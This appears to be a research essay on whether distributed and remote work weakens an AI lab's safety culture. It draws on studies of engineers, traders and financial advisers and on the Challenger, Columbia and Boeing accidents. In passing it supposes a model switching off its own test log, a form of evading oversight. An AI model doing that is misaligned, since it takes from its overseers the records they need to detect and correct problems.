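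Engineers on teams split by a ten-minute walk got no more feedback than those on teams spread across the country. Even one distant teammate affected the others, because most teams moved a whole meeting online if one person could not attend in person. Engineers in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback when a teammate sat elsewhere. When 16 teams became split by hiring someone elsewhere, feedback between the original members dropped sharply, although with so few teams this could be chance. An AI lab that adds one London engineer to a San Francisco team might therefore also reduce feedback among the engineers in San Francisco.

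Newcomers lost more feedback than established engineers when the offices closed. Recent recruits on one-building teams lost about two more comments per change than recent recruits on split teams, and for young engineers the difference was about two and a half. Women lost 3.7 comments and men 1.0, partly because women asked fewer people for feedback once they could not ask in person. The researchers detected no effect among engineers who were neither young nor new to the firm, the group that already knew the team's norms and could do without its comments.

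Giving all this feedback took up senior engineers' time. Those on one-building teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those on split teams, a large gap given that the average engineer added about two a month to the main code. The difference disappeared when the offices closed. One senior engineer at the retailer, who had felt more productive at home, called the findings "a punch in the gut". A lab that judged remote work by its senior staff's output would see an improvement, and would notice only later that the juniors had learned less.

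The return to the office allowed a second test. The company first encouraged two days a week, but engineers came in for an average of 0.6, and code quality barely changed. When it then required three days, they averaged 1.9. Engineers whose teammates belonged to the same office became 1.4 percentage points less likely than those on scattered teams to introduce a bug serious enough for an immediate rollback, a sizeable improvement given that such bugs occurred in 3.5% of programs. They also wrote 11.7% fewer programs. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two buildings, because engineers on scattered teams were older and had been at the firm longer, though the researchers adjusted for both.

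Some of the benefit of sitting together lasted after the office closed. During the closure, engineers who had previously sat with their teams introduced fewer bugs than those who had not, even though both groups were now at home and received similar feedback. If safety habits work the same way, a newcomer's first months in the office could matter well after they leave it. But a missing log in one test run out of four hundred is not obvious within minutes, as a bug that takes down a shopping site is, so the habit of investigating it may be harder to teach and easier to lose.

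### Two days a week at home

The best evidence in favour of hybrid work comes from Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month randomised trial there with 1,612 engineers, marketers and finance staff, starting in August 2021. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those with even-numbered birthdays came in all five days.

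Over the six months, 7.2% of the office group quit, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group. The trial found no effect on performance grades or on how much code engineers wrote, and no sign of a difference in promotions. An early draft by Bloom and colleagues had reported that the hybrid group wrote 8% more code. Managers had expected hybrid work to reduce productivity by 2.6% on average, but by the end they thought it raised productivity by 1%.

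Performance reviews at Trip.com score people on separate tasks, which the researchers sorted into nine categories. Hybrid staff scored no differently in the "risk" category, which covers compliance, monitoring, safety, rules and privacy. This is some evidence that working two days at home does not make people careless about rules, though the scores are managers' grades at a travel company and would not reflect a concern that nobody raised.

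The performance results cover two years, but only the first of the four half-yearly reviews compares people who were working under different rules, because Trip.com extended hybrid work to everybody in February 2022. The later reviews could show a delayed effect of the first six months, but not the effect of two years of hybrid work. Staff also used the option sparingly, and tended to work from home only on Fridays.

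The trial involved different people from the retailer study, so the results do not contradict each other. Trip.com excluded interns and recruits on probation because it thought they especially needed to learn on site. Participants had been at Trip.com for 6.4 years on average, compared with 1.4 years for the retailer's engineers. A lab that doubles its staff in a year looks much more like the retailer. Bloom and colleagues doubt that their results would extend to people who come in one day a week or less, because of possible problems with training, innovation and culture.

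Lower turnover helps to preserve a culture because the people who leave take their knowledge of its norms with them. If Trip.com's six-monthly rates continued for three years, the share of the original staff still there would be

$$0.928^6 \approx 64\%$$

with full-time office work and

$$0.952^6 \approx 74\%$$

with hybrid work. A newcomer would have ten more veterans to learn from out of every hundred. The estimate is imprecise, however, and the true difference in quitting over the six months could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly five percentage points. Hybrid work also made no difference to how many managers left, and managers' reactions teach a good deal of the culture.

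Hybrid work lowers the share of newcomers less in a fast-growing lab. In a lab of constant size, at Trip.com's resignation rates, newcomers would make up about 9% of staff after a year with hybrid work and 14% without it. If the lab doubled in size that year, the shares would be about 55% and 57%, because it would hire far more people to grow than to replace those who resigned.

The people who learned the most do not necessarily stay. While the retailer's offices were closed, other firms hired away 1.2% of the engineers from one-building teams each month, compared with 0.9% of those from split teams. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that the extra feedback had made engineers from one-building teams more attractive to other employers. The retailer hired older engineers during the closure, presumably because it could no longer train younger ones as well. An AI lab could do the same, but experienced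 recruits bring their previous employer's norms.

### What the other office does not know

People in different places also misunderstand one another, even when they are in regular contact. *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* (Cramton, 2001) attributes many of these misunderstandings to a lack of mutual knowledge, which is knowledge that people share and know they share. Two engineers who watched a test fail together can discuss it without explaining what happened. If one was in another city, the other has to guess what that colleague knows, and may be wrong.

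Cramton followed 13 teams of graduate students who spent seven weeks planning an internet business. Each team had six members, two at each of three universities, and they worked mostly by email. From 1,649 emails, chat records and the students' own accounts, Cramton identified five recurring problems:

- *Missing context.* Students vanished for spring break without telling partners who had a deadline. One pair refused to hold an online chat, unaware that their partners' grade depended on it.
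- *Uneven information.* One student, Paul, sent six emails to a list that left out his teammate Don. Paul thought Don was ignoring him, and Don had every reason to think that Paul was doing nothing.
- *Unclear emphasis.* A request that mattered greatly to its sender came last in a long email, and the recipient later insisted that he had never heard of it.
- *Different speeds.* Some students could read email at any hour and others only on campus, so some replies came days late.
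- *Silence.* It meant, at various times, agreement, strong disagreement, a holiday, a technical fault, or that nobody had noticed the question.

Suppose the engineer in London asks colleagues in San Francisco whether they have ever seen a model switch off its log. If nobody answers, the engineer may conclude that the behaviour is known and harmless, when nobody has read the message.

Students tended to blame such failures on their partners' character rather than their circumstances. Even after Paul discovered the mistake in his mailing list, he described the episode as a power struggle. Hostile coalitions formed in seven of the 13 teams. Cramton compares this with experiments in which two family members had to follow a route on maps that, unknown to them, were different. Some pairs questioned the maps, while others blamed each other ("You give damned bad explanations!"). Blaming the situation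 tended to lead to a better solution. Similarly, after a few unanswered messages, two offices of an AI lab that hold the same safety norm could each come to believe that the other does not.

The students are an extreme case because they were strangers with no common employer, their teachers set different requirements, and they used the tools of the time. Workers with longer to adapt may do better. *Navigating the mutual knowledge problem* (Koppman and Gupta, 2014) compares two matched product development teams over ten months and describes practices that workers developed themselves to work around the lack of common ground.

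Cramton had no comparison teams whose members all worked in one place. Mortensen and Hinds compared such co-located teams with distributed ones in *Conflict and Shared Identity in Geographically Distributed Teams*. In distributed teams, members who felt a stronger shared identity reported less conflict over the work. In co-located teams, identity made no such difference. They later compared 22 co-located and 21 distributed teams at a large multinational. The distributed teams reported more conflict, both over the work and between people. A shared identity weakened the link between distance and personal conflict, and a shared context weakened the link between distance and conflict over the work. Spontaneous conversation played a central part in both.

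Conflict over the work is not always bad for safety, since a lab should want its staff to argue about a run that looks odd. But in their first study, Mortensen and Hinds found some support for the idea that conflict harms performance more in distributed teams. The results are correlations, so it is also possible that quarrelling less makes people feel more like one team.

### Does the team replace the company?

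If contact between groups shrinks, a person's own team may become their main source of culture. *The Value of Team Culture* (Herlihy, 2023), a master's thesis, examined this at a software company of about 350 people in the south-eastern United States. More than 80% of staff answered each of the company's surveys in 2020 and 2022. In 2020, 13% of respondents worked remotely. By 2022, 97% worked from home all or most of the time.

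Herlihy used the answers to predict commitment, meaning whether people intended to stay and would apply for their job again. In 2020, people's opinion of the company's culture predicted commitment strongly, and their opinion of their immediate colleagues added almost nothing. In 2022, both predicted it. Each extra point on the team scale was associated with 0.27 points more commitment, up from a statistically insignificant 0.07 in 2020, while the figure for company culture fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.66. No written comments mentioned team culture in 2020 and 32 did in 2022, though the total number of comments also nearly doubled. One person wrote that they loved their job and team "in spite of" the company's leadership.

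Remote work may not have caused the change. Almost everybody went remote between the two surveys, so Herlihy could not separate its effect from that of the pandemic or a changing workforce. The surveys were anonymous, so nobody knows how many people answered both. Herlihy analysed each year separately and did not test whether the difference between them could be due to chance. The team questions covered whether colleagues were caring and open to ideas, which is closer to psychological safety than to a shared view of what counts as dangerous.

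Local norms may gradually replace company-wide ones when staff work apart. This is an inference from indirect evidence, since none of these studies tracked whether any norm diverged between groups. Microsoft's groups became more closely connected internally and spent less time with other groups, Cramton's teams split by location, and the commitment of Herlihy's respondents became more closely tied to their immediate colleagues. However, the company's culture was still the stronger predictor of commitment in 2022, two years after staff went home.

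The inference is more plausible for a lab with several offices than for a fully remote one. People in a London office still watch and correct each other every day, so they can develop their own norms. People who all work from home do this less, even within their team, as the loss of comments from teammates at the retailer suggests, and their newcomers may learn any norms only weakly. A lab with a London office and many home workers could have both problems, with separate norms in the office and weak norms among the people at home.

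## Do people who work apart break more rules or stay silent more often?

People who work away from their colleagues might break more rules, because no manager is watching and nobody nearby would disapprove, or fewer, because they no longer see colleagues getting away with it. The best evidence comes from finance, and it mostly supports the prediction that they break fewer. The evidence on whether they stay silent about problems more often is weaker. Remote staff report less misconduct than office staff do, but mainly because they see less of it.

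### Traders sent home from a London bank

In March 2020 an emergency rule let traders in Britain work from home for the first time. *Work-from-home and the risk of securities misconduct* (Cumming, Firth and colleagues, 2023) used the change to study 162 traders at one of the country's five largest banks, from January 2019 to March 2021.

The bank could not seat everybody two metres apart, so it sent many traders home. It mostly chose by desk, or team of traders, but it kept a few critical roles in the office and made exceptions for individual needs, such as a child at home. It told the researchers that fraud risk played no part in the choice. The researchers used door-pass records to identify 86 traders who worked at home on at least 98% of days during lockdown. The other 76 formed the office group.

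The office group did not come in every day. If hardly anyone had worked from home before lockdown, the study's averages imply that the group spent roughly 40% of its lockdown days at home. The study therefore compares full-time home working with something closer to hybrid work.

Cumming and colleagues measured misconduct by counting alerts from the bank's software, which checks trades and messages against the rules and flags apparent breaches. They included only alerts that had survived two rounds of review and were serious enough for the surveillance team to ask the business for an explanation. Trading alerts cover suspicious deals, such as wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to fake market activity. Communication alerts cover problems such as deceptive language or leaked secrets in calls, emails and chats. Some alerts turn out to involve no misconduct, so the researchers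 assume that the number of alerts rises and falls with actual misconduct.

Alerts were rare, with 138 in 88,441 working days. To make the numbers easier to read, the researchers converted the chance of an alert on one day, $p$, into the chance of at least one in a working year of 220 days:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{220}.$$

Applied to the study's daily rates, the formula gives these yearly probabilities:

| | Before lockdown | During lockdown |
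|---|---|---|
| Office group | 36.9% | 46.0% |
| Home group | 18.8% | 13.1% |
| Gap, in percentage points (before rounding) | 18.2 | 32.9 |

The first gap is a selection effect. When everybody worked in the office, the traders whom the bank later sent home were already 18.2 points less likely to cause an alert. The bank may have unintentionally picked its more careful traders. SIOP (2025), a review from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, warns that most research on remote work cannot rule out this sort of selection, because it relies on surveys that compare people who already work in different places.

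During lockdown the gap between the home and office groups widened by 14.7 points, which is the estimated effect of working from home. Only about 5.6 points came from a fall in the home group's risk, and the other 9.1 came from a rise in the office group's. The estimate therefore assumes that the home group's risk would have risen by the same amount as the office group's if its members had stayed in the office. Alerts in the two groups had followed similar trends before lockdown, which supports this assumption. But if the home group's daily rate would instead have risen by the same proportion as the office group's, the effect shrinks to about 11 points.

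The result also rests on few events. The home group caused 25 alerts before lockdown and 13 during it, and one trader caused nine of the office group's 51. In the simplest model, the effect could be due to chance. In models designed for rare events, which the researchers prefer, it is significant at the 10% level for all alerts and at the 5% level for trading alerts. Working from home had no detectable effect on communication alerts, whose daily rate roughly doubled in both groups.

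### Why the press figure is bigger

A *Fortune* commentary by Tsipursky (2023), *New research suggests bankers are 5 times less likely to engage in financial misconduct*, gave the chance of an alert as 7.3% at home and 37.6% in the office. This 30-point gap is twice the study's estimate.

Those figures cover only trading alerts during lockdown. For trading alerts before lockdown, the same formula gives 16.0% and 32.0%, so more than half of the gap reported in the press already existed when both groups sat on the same trading floor. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves about 14 points, close to the estimate for all alerts. A lab that compared its remote and office staff today, without figures from before they separated, would repeat the headline's mistake of attributing the whole gap to where people work.

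### Would the bank have caught them at home?

The software examines a trade wherever the trader sits, so it is unconvincing to object that traders at home broke just as many rules in their trades without being caught. *Covid, Work-from-Home, and Securities Misconduct* (2021), an earlier draft of the study, says the bank used the same software settings for both groups.

The objection is stronger for conversations. The bank monitors its own phones, email and chat, but a trader at home can use a personal phone unseen. The Star's *Cyber hacks and WhatsApp chats heighten risks for remote traders* (2021) reported a London industry body's warning that remote traders were making more use of unmonitored services such as WhatsApp. But two traders who planned a wash trade on WhatsApp would still have to make the trade, and the software would pick it up. If the home group had moved its dubious conversations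 to private phones, its communication alerts should also have fallen relative to the office group's, but they did not. This is weak evidence because the home group had only six such alerts during lockdown.

Traders at home might also have traded less and so had fewer chances to break a rule. Cumming and colleagues could not rule this out, but the bank concluded in its own review that trading volume did not explain the change.

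The researchers could not establish why working from home helped. Traders at home may have heard fewer tips and rumours, or seen fewer colleagues bend the rules. The study also covers only one bank in an unusual year, and traders may return to old habits once working from home stops being new.

Evidence from a much wider set of firms supports the same conclusion. In *Fraud at a Distance?*, Barrios, Guo and Zhu (2025) found that financial misconduct fell sharply after 2020 at firms whose work could easily be done from home. They consider such misconduct a team activity that needs trust and face-to-face contact. The falls were larger in firms that relied heavily on teamwork. They were also larger in firms with effective internal controls, so remote work may have reduced misconduct most at firms that were already good at catching it.

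*Home Office*, a computerised experiment that separates the effect of location from the effect of who chooses to work remotely, supports the opposite prediction. People worked equally hard in both places but misreported more when telecommuting. The conflicting findings can both be true if distance mainly prevents misconduct that needs a partner. People can exaggerate their own results alone, and may find it easier with nobody around.

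### New colleagues, new habits

The London study cannot show whether traders copy one another. Colleagues often behave alike, for at least three possible reasons: they influence each other, similar people choose the same employer, or everyone responds to the same bonus scheme. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) isolated the effect of influence among American financial advisers by studying what happened when advisory firms merged.

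Two imaginary firms, each with a branch in Boston and one in Chicago, illustrate the method. One firm buys the other, and the branches in each city then share an office. Some of the buyer's Boston advisers have a history of fraud, but none of its Chicago advisers do. Two advisers from the acquired firm, one in each city, share an employer before and after the merger, but only the one in Boston gains colleagues with a history of fraud. If the Boston adviser then becomes more likely to commit fraud than the one in Chicago, the reason cannot be anything that affects the whole firm, including its motives for merging.

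The study covered 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. It counted an adviser as having committed fraud if a customer complained in writing and the complaint was neither withdrawn nor dismissed by arbitrators. Advisers whose new colleagues had an above-average rate of past fraud were 38% more likely to commit fraud over the next three years than advisers from the same firm who joined branches with less past fraud. The absolute change is small. About 1.8% of all the advisers committed fraud in those three years, and a 38% increase would raise that to about 2.5%.

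Branches can still differ in other ways, such as how strictly managers supervise them, but the effect was almost the same when the researchers left out supervisors, and it persisted when they compared branches of one firm within a single county. They also simulated assigning advisers to branches at random 5,000 times and never got an estimate even half as large as the real one. They found weaker evidence that larger branches influenced smaller ones more than the reverse, and that people copied colleagues of their own age or ethnicity more. Dimmock and colleagues (2018) later published the study in the *Journal of Finance* with the same main conclusion.

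Peer influence could explain part of the rise in alerts among the office group in London. Before lockdown, the traders who kept coming in had caused alerts at more than twice the rate of those who later left the office, and during lockdown they shared the floor mostly with one another. Turbulent markets might explain the rise just as well.

Working close together seems to pass on whatever norms prevail locally. Sitting near colleagues brought engineers at the retailer described earlier more corrections and better code, but in a branch with a history of fraud, it exposed advisers to fraud. Barrios and colleagues found that misconduct fell more in firms whose staff had rated the culture and leadership poorly before the pandemic, which would fit the idea that working from home removes people from a bad example. A lab should therefore find out what newcomers would learn in the office before it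 orders everybody back to protect its safety culture.

### Fewer reports or fewer witnesses?

The consultancy Gartner (2022) announced that the rate at which employees report misconduct had fallen 30% from its pre-pandemic level. It argued that remote staff feel less a part of their company's culture and see little personal benefit in speaking up. But the 30% figure compares two periods, so it doesn't show whether remote staff report less than office staff.

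*The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), by the American ethics organisation ECI, makes the second comparison. ECI surveyed 2,845 employees of American companies in 2022 and early 2023 and grouped them by whether they worked at home, on site or "on the road", for example at a client's premises.

| | Remote | On site | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw misconduct | 29% | 50% | 56% |
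| Reported it, if they saw it | 59% | 63% | 78% |
| Suffered retaliation, if they reported it | 42% | 46% | 74% |
| Saw and reported it, per 100 staff | 17 | 32 | 44 |

Remote staff's lower reporting rate explains little of their low figure in the last row, which multiplies the first two. If they had reported what they saw as often as on-site staff did, the figure would have risen only from 17 to 18. The four-point difference in reporting rates could also be chance, since only about 200 of the remote staff had seen anything. Reporting had fallen since 2020 in all three groups, from 69% to 63% on site and from 68% to 59% at home, so remote work cannot be the only reason people reported less.

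People on the road also work away from their colleagues, yet they were the most likely to report misconduct. They also suffered the most retaliation and were the least likely to describe their company's ethical culture as strong. ECI suggests that remote staff still deal mainly with their own colleagues, while people on the road may take on the culture of the site where they work. It found the three groups similar in age, seniority and type of company, but it does not list the kind of work they did.

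Remote staff might see less misconduct because less of it happens around them, or because they miss what does happen. The survey cannot distinguish the two, and the difference matters a great deal for safety because nobody can raise a concern about a test result they never saw. The number of concerns raised is also ambiguous. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, noted in its own misconduct survey that many complaints can be a sign of a healthy culture in which people expect managers to listen, and few complaints can be a sign of the opposite.

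Some remote staff may report problems to outsiders instead. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received 6,900 tips in the year to September 2020, 31% more than its previous record, according to Proskauer's *Bloomberg SEC receives record number of whistleblower tips from remote employees*. A psychologist quoted there thinks that people who feel disconnected from work are more comfortable speaking up. But the first half of that year was largely before lockdown, so remote work cannot explain the whole increase. The law firm Freshfields suggests that staff who feel distant may go outside the company because they do not know or trust its own reporting channels.

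### Feeling safe at a distance

Teams have usually built psychological safety in person. Tkalich, Smite and colleagues studied Norwegian software developers in *What happens to psychological safety when going remote?* (2022). The developers' company had good practices for building psychological safety, but most of these practices depended on meeting face to face.

Remote groups can find other ways to build psychological safety. *Repatterning Interactions in Remote Work Environments*, published in *Organization Science*, followed a professional services organisation for seven years as it moved from office to remote work, drawing on 275 interviews and about 330 hours of observation. On video calls, workers saw each other's children and heard each other's dogs, and they began to talk more about their lives outside work. They came to see each other as people with their own troubles, which made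 them feel safer in the group. Earlier research had mostly described leaders creating psychological safety by example, but these groups created it themselves.

The study explains how the process can work, but it followed a single organisation, so it cannot show how often this happens. The psychological safety it describes concerned matters such as who could work when, and someone who is comfortable telling the team that they are leaving early to collect a child may still be afraid to say that a launch should be delayed.

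Hybrid work may make little difference to psychological safety on average while helping some people and harming others. Back, Back and Kriuchkov (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field?*, surveyed 832 employees of a Finnish university and detected no overall effect. But women and racial and language minorities felt safer in hybrid work than on site, while staff with sensory disabilities felt less safe. The researchers had expected screens to hide some status cues. Feeling safer may not be enough to make people ask more questions, since the retailer's women engineers asked fewer people for feedback once everyone worked from home. Sean Martin of the University of Virginia has also found that the option of remote work makes some employees more willing to speak, especially those who fear that they know less than everyone expects. His research is unpublished but is described in Academy of Management's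 *Remote work can help employees speak their minds*, where he adds that these employees are not necessarily a majority.

Psychological safety may matter more in scattered teams because they have more misunderstandings to clear up. In *Unpacking the concept of virtuality*, Gibson and Gibbs (2006) examined four features that often occur together in these teams: distance between members, dependence on electronic communication, changing membership and a mix of nationalities. They concluded that each can hinder innovation, and that a psychologically safe communication climate, in which people feel free to ask questions and disagree, reduces the harm. They studied innovation rather than safety, but both depend on people mentioning half-formed ideas, such as a suspicion about a missing log.

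### A wash trade and a missing log

Some of an AI lab's rules resemble the bank's. A lab can specify who may copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and which tests must run before a launch. Wherever staff work, software can check whether they follow these rules. For such rules, the trader study gives a lab some reason not to fear remote work, provided it monitors staff as thoroughly at home as in the office.

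The missing log is different because no rule requires an engineer to spend a day investigating one odd run in four hundred, so no software raises an alert when the engineer ignores it. A trader may need a tip or a colleague's help to break the rules, and both are harder to get from home, but an engineer can label the run a "known glitch" without anyone's help. The ways distance probably helped at the bank therefore mostly don't apply here, but the loss of feedback that engineers suffered at the retailer is relevant, because a reviewer's comment may be the only thing that makes the engineer look again.

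The adviser study is a closer match. One of the most common complaints was that an adviser had recommended investments unsuited to the client's goals or appetite for risk. An adviser needs judgement to recognise an unsuitable investment, much as an engineer does to decide whether an odd test run matters. If new colleagues can change what an adviser considers acceptable for a client, they can probably change what an engineer considers normal in a test.

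The researchers in the trader study could count complaints, because clients eventually notice their losses. But when an engineer at home dismisses an odd run, there may be no record that anybody should have been worried. To repeat the study on judgements like this, a lab would have to plant odd runs in its own test results and see who asked about them.

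## What happened when safety-critical organisations were spread over several sites?

A concern that nobody raises usually leaves no record. After a disaster, though, investigators can ask everyone involved what they knew, whom they told and what the listeners took them to mean. One of the fullest such records covers the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The engineers who feared for the shuttle raised their concerns the night before the launch, on a telephone call between three states.

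### Thirty-four people on one call

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work, and the shuttle took off from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight, and they asked for a teleconference.

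The Rogers Commission's June 1986 report on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident listed everyone on the final call.

| Site | People | Among them | What they missed while Utah was on mute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol, Utah | 14 | Engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson; four vice-presidents | Others expected a cancellation |
| Marshall, Alabama | 15 | George Hardy, deputy director of science and engineering; Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of shuttle projects | Engineers in Utah still objected |
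| Kennedy, Florida | 5 | Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager; his superior, Stanley Reinartz; Allan McDonald of Thiokol | Engineers in Utah still objected |

The misunderstandings began on a shorter call at 5:45 pm. Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while Reinartz thought it was only raising questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager one level up, but Reinartz decided not to.

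On the main call, three hours later, Boisjoly explained his worry that the O-rings would seal too slowly in the cold. At ignition, pressure inside the rocket opens the joint slightly, and the O-ring has to move fast enough to seal it. He was fairly comfortable about the first 0.17 seconds but much less so about what came after. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly, which he compared to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. On the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past the first ring and turned the grease behind it jet black. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

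The argument was weakened because a flight at 75°F had leaked too. Boisjoly answered that it had leaked much less, but he could not quantify the effect of cold when asked. Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April to meet it. He later testified that he had met nobody outside the Florida room who remembered his words about April, so the most notorious remark of the evening may not have been transmitted to the other sites.

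Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, then asked for five minutes to talk privately. Utah went on mute for half an hour.

### With the line muted

Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the Utah room, told his colleagues that they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again but gave up when he saw that he was not getting through. Boisjoly tried to persuade them with photographs of the blackened grease. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. Lund explained afterwards that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly. This time Thiokol's staff tried and failed to prove that the rocket would fail.

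In Florida, McDonald spent the same half hour arguing for a delay. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the conditions for which the motor was qualified. The participants in Utah and Alabama heard none of this. They had last heard McDonald just before the line went quiet, when he asked his colleagues to consider Hardy's point about the backup O-ring. Hardy took this request as support for launching.

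*Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) reports that people at both NASA sites expected Thiokol to stand by its advice, and that the top decision-maker from Marshall was already listing whom to call to stop the launch. The engineers in Utah could not have known this. When Thiokol came back on the line, Kilminster read out a rationale for flying. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

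The engineers in Utah fell silent because they had lost the argument and saw no point in going on, but to those listening in Alabama and Florida the silence sounded like agreement. Cramton's student teams, which were working on business plans, misread one another's silences in much the same way, though with less at stake.

Distance probably mattered most at this moment, because Hardy had already said on the call that he would not launch over Thiokol's objections. If he had been able to see Boisjoly's face, he might well have asked another question. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, later testified that he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed. His testimony may reflect hindsight, but Hardy made his statement before the disaster.

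Another warning was weakened the next morning when one intermediary passed it from California to the launch meeting in Florida. Ice had formed all over the launch tower, though it did not cause the accident. The head of the shuttle division at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was following events from California. He told his managers at Kennedy to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch. One of them told the launch meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich understood this as a small extra risk, and even the Rogers Commission found it hard to call the statement a recommendation against launching.

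### What a single room would not have fixed

Much of the failure occurred between people who were in the same place. Boisjoly and Thompson sat with the managers who overruled them. McDonald argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in person and failed to persuade them. At five in the morning, Mulloy and Reinartz told Lucas face to face that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that it had been dealt with. The launch director worked at Kennedy but did not learn of the dispute. Soon after the teleconference, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings because he considered that question closed at his own level. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, said that if he had just argued for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

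By then NASA had tolerated O-ring damage for years. In July 1985 it had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the damage, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Vaughan points out that the engineers who objected in January had repeatedly recommended flying despite the damage. Some of their charts that night came from earlier presentations that had supported a launch, and managers who had seen those charts before did not see them as a warning.

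Schedule pressure was subtler than people often suppose. Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline so that NASA could decide before it began fuelling at half past midnight. They divided up the charts and never reviewed them together, and some of the data in the charts seemed to contradict their conclusion. Aldrich later recalled that the launch team was frustrated by repeated delays to the previous mission and felt almost foolish about one of them, but he denied that critical press coverage could have goaded NASA into launching. Vaughan argues that the managers were not knowingly gambling, because they could have waited for that afternoon's launch window, when forecasters expected 40–50°F.

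Vaughan and the Rogers Commission disagree about blame. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. Vaughan calls the decision to launch a mistake rather than misconduct. She found that NASA's managers followed every launch rule they had, that some of Thiokol's engineers favoured launching, and that all but two of the engineers thought the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince anyone.

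Neither account makes distance the main cause, and I would be hard to defend doing so.

NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions with the same scattered organisation, so distance alone cannot explain the loss of Challenger. Because damage had been accepted for years, the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, and the schedule left them one evening to do it. Because of the distance, NASA staff in Alabama did not know that the engineers were still unconvinced. Putting everyone in one room would probably have exposed the disagreement, though McDonald's experience suggests that it would not have changed Mulloy's mind.

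### Columbia and the missing photographs

Seventeen years later the technology had improved, but engineers still could not get their concerns across. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle *Columbia* 82 seconds after launch. The damage caused the shuttle to break up on its return, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes almost the reverse of the *Challenger* call. Word of the foam strike spread through NASA within a day. Engineers at four centres started work on it without waiting for orders and formed their own email groups. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit because they could not judge the severity of the damage without pictures.

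Engineers at Kennedy asked the Defense Department directly for pictures of the shuttle. Shuttle managers cancelled the request and apologised to the department for the breach of "proper channels". The managers told the team assessing the damage to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, but did not explain how. The team, by now demoralised, left its slide about better images out of its next presentation. A manager then gave the mission's leaders a short spoken summary of that presentation and did not mention the engineers' uncertainty.

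Staff at different sites readily heard about the strike, but this did not give them the authority to act on it. The Board attributes this largely to status. Location mattered partly because it indicated a person's status. Engineers at the Langley centre in Virginia, who were on the edge of the shuttle programme, kept their worries to emails among themselves and later said that people "need to stick to their expertise". Managers listened to a tile specialist whose office was inside the programme, although he lacked the expertise to judge damage to the part of the wing that was struck.

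The chapter's parallels with *Challenger* are less independent than they look, because Vaughan's CV lists her as its author. The cancelled request and the missing slide are matters of record regardless of who wrote the chapter.

### Did Boeing move too far from its engineers?

In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, where it designed and built most of its airliners, to Chicago. Phil Condit, then chief executive, saw the distance as an advantage because he believed that executives based near a company's main business inevitably get drawn into its daily operations. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, critics argued that executives two thousand miles from their engineers had stopped hearing about problems. In 2022 Boeing announced that it would move its headquarters again, to Arlington, Virginia.

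Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. In its February 2024 report, the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company. Staff it interviewed doubted they could report safety concerns openly and without retaliation, and changes to the company's safety procedures had confused many of them. These findings fit the critics' account, but they describe a gap between ranks, which can also arise when executives and engineers work in the same building.

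Barkett and colleagues give another explanation for the crashes. Competition from Airbus's new A320neo pushed Boeing to modify the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The modified aircraft needed software that could push its nose down, and Boeing gradually gave that software more power while letting it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety checking on behalf of the regulator, the FAA, whose managers overruled their own engineers. All of this could have happened without a distant head office, and the managers who ran the 737 programme had stayed in the Seattle area.

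The move is even harder to judge because it came four years after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, which many former employees blame for a new emphasis on cost. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The aircraft had left the factory near Seattle without the bolts that should have held the panel in place, even though the people who removed them and the people who should have noticed worked in the same building. The move may have made existing problems worse, but nobody has found a way to measure by how much.

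### When risk moves between members

Grabowski and Roberts (1999), in *Risk Mitigation in Virtual Organizations*, tried to explain in general terms why scattered organisations are prone to such failures. They used "virtual organisation" to mean a group of members, possibly separate companies, that are in different places, share a long-term goal and work together mainly through information technology. They argued that risk can migrate from one member to another, and that a shared commitment to safety is hard to sustain when each member also has its own goals.

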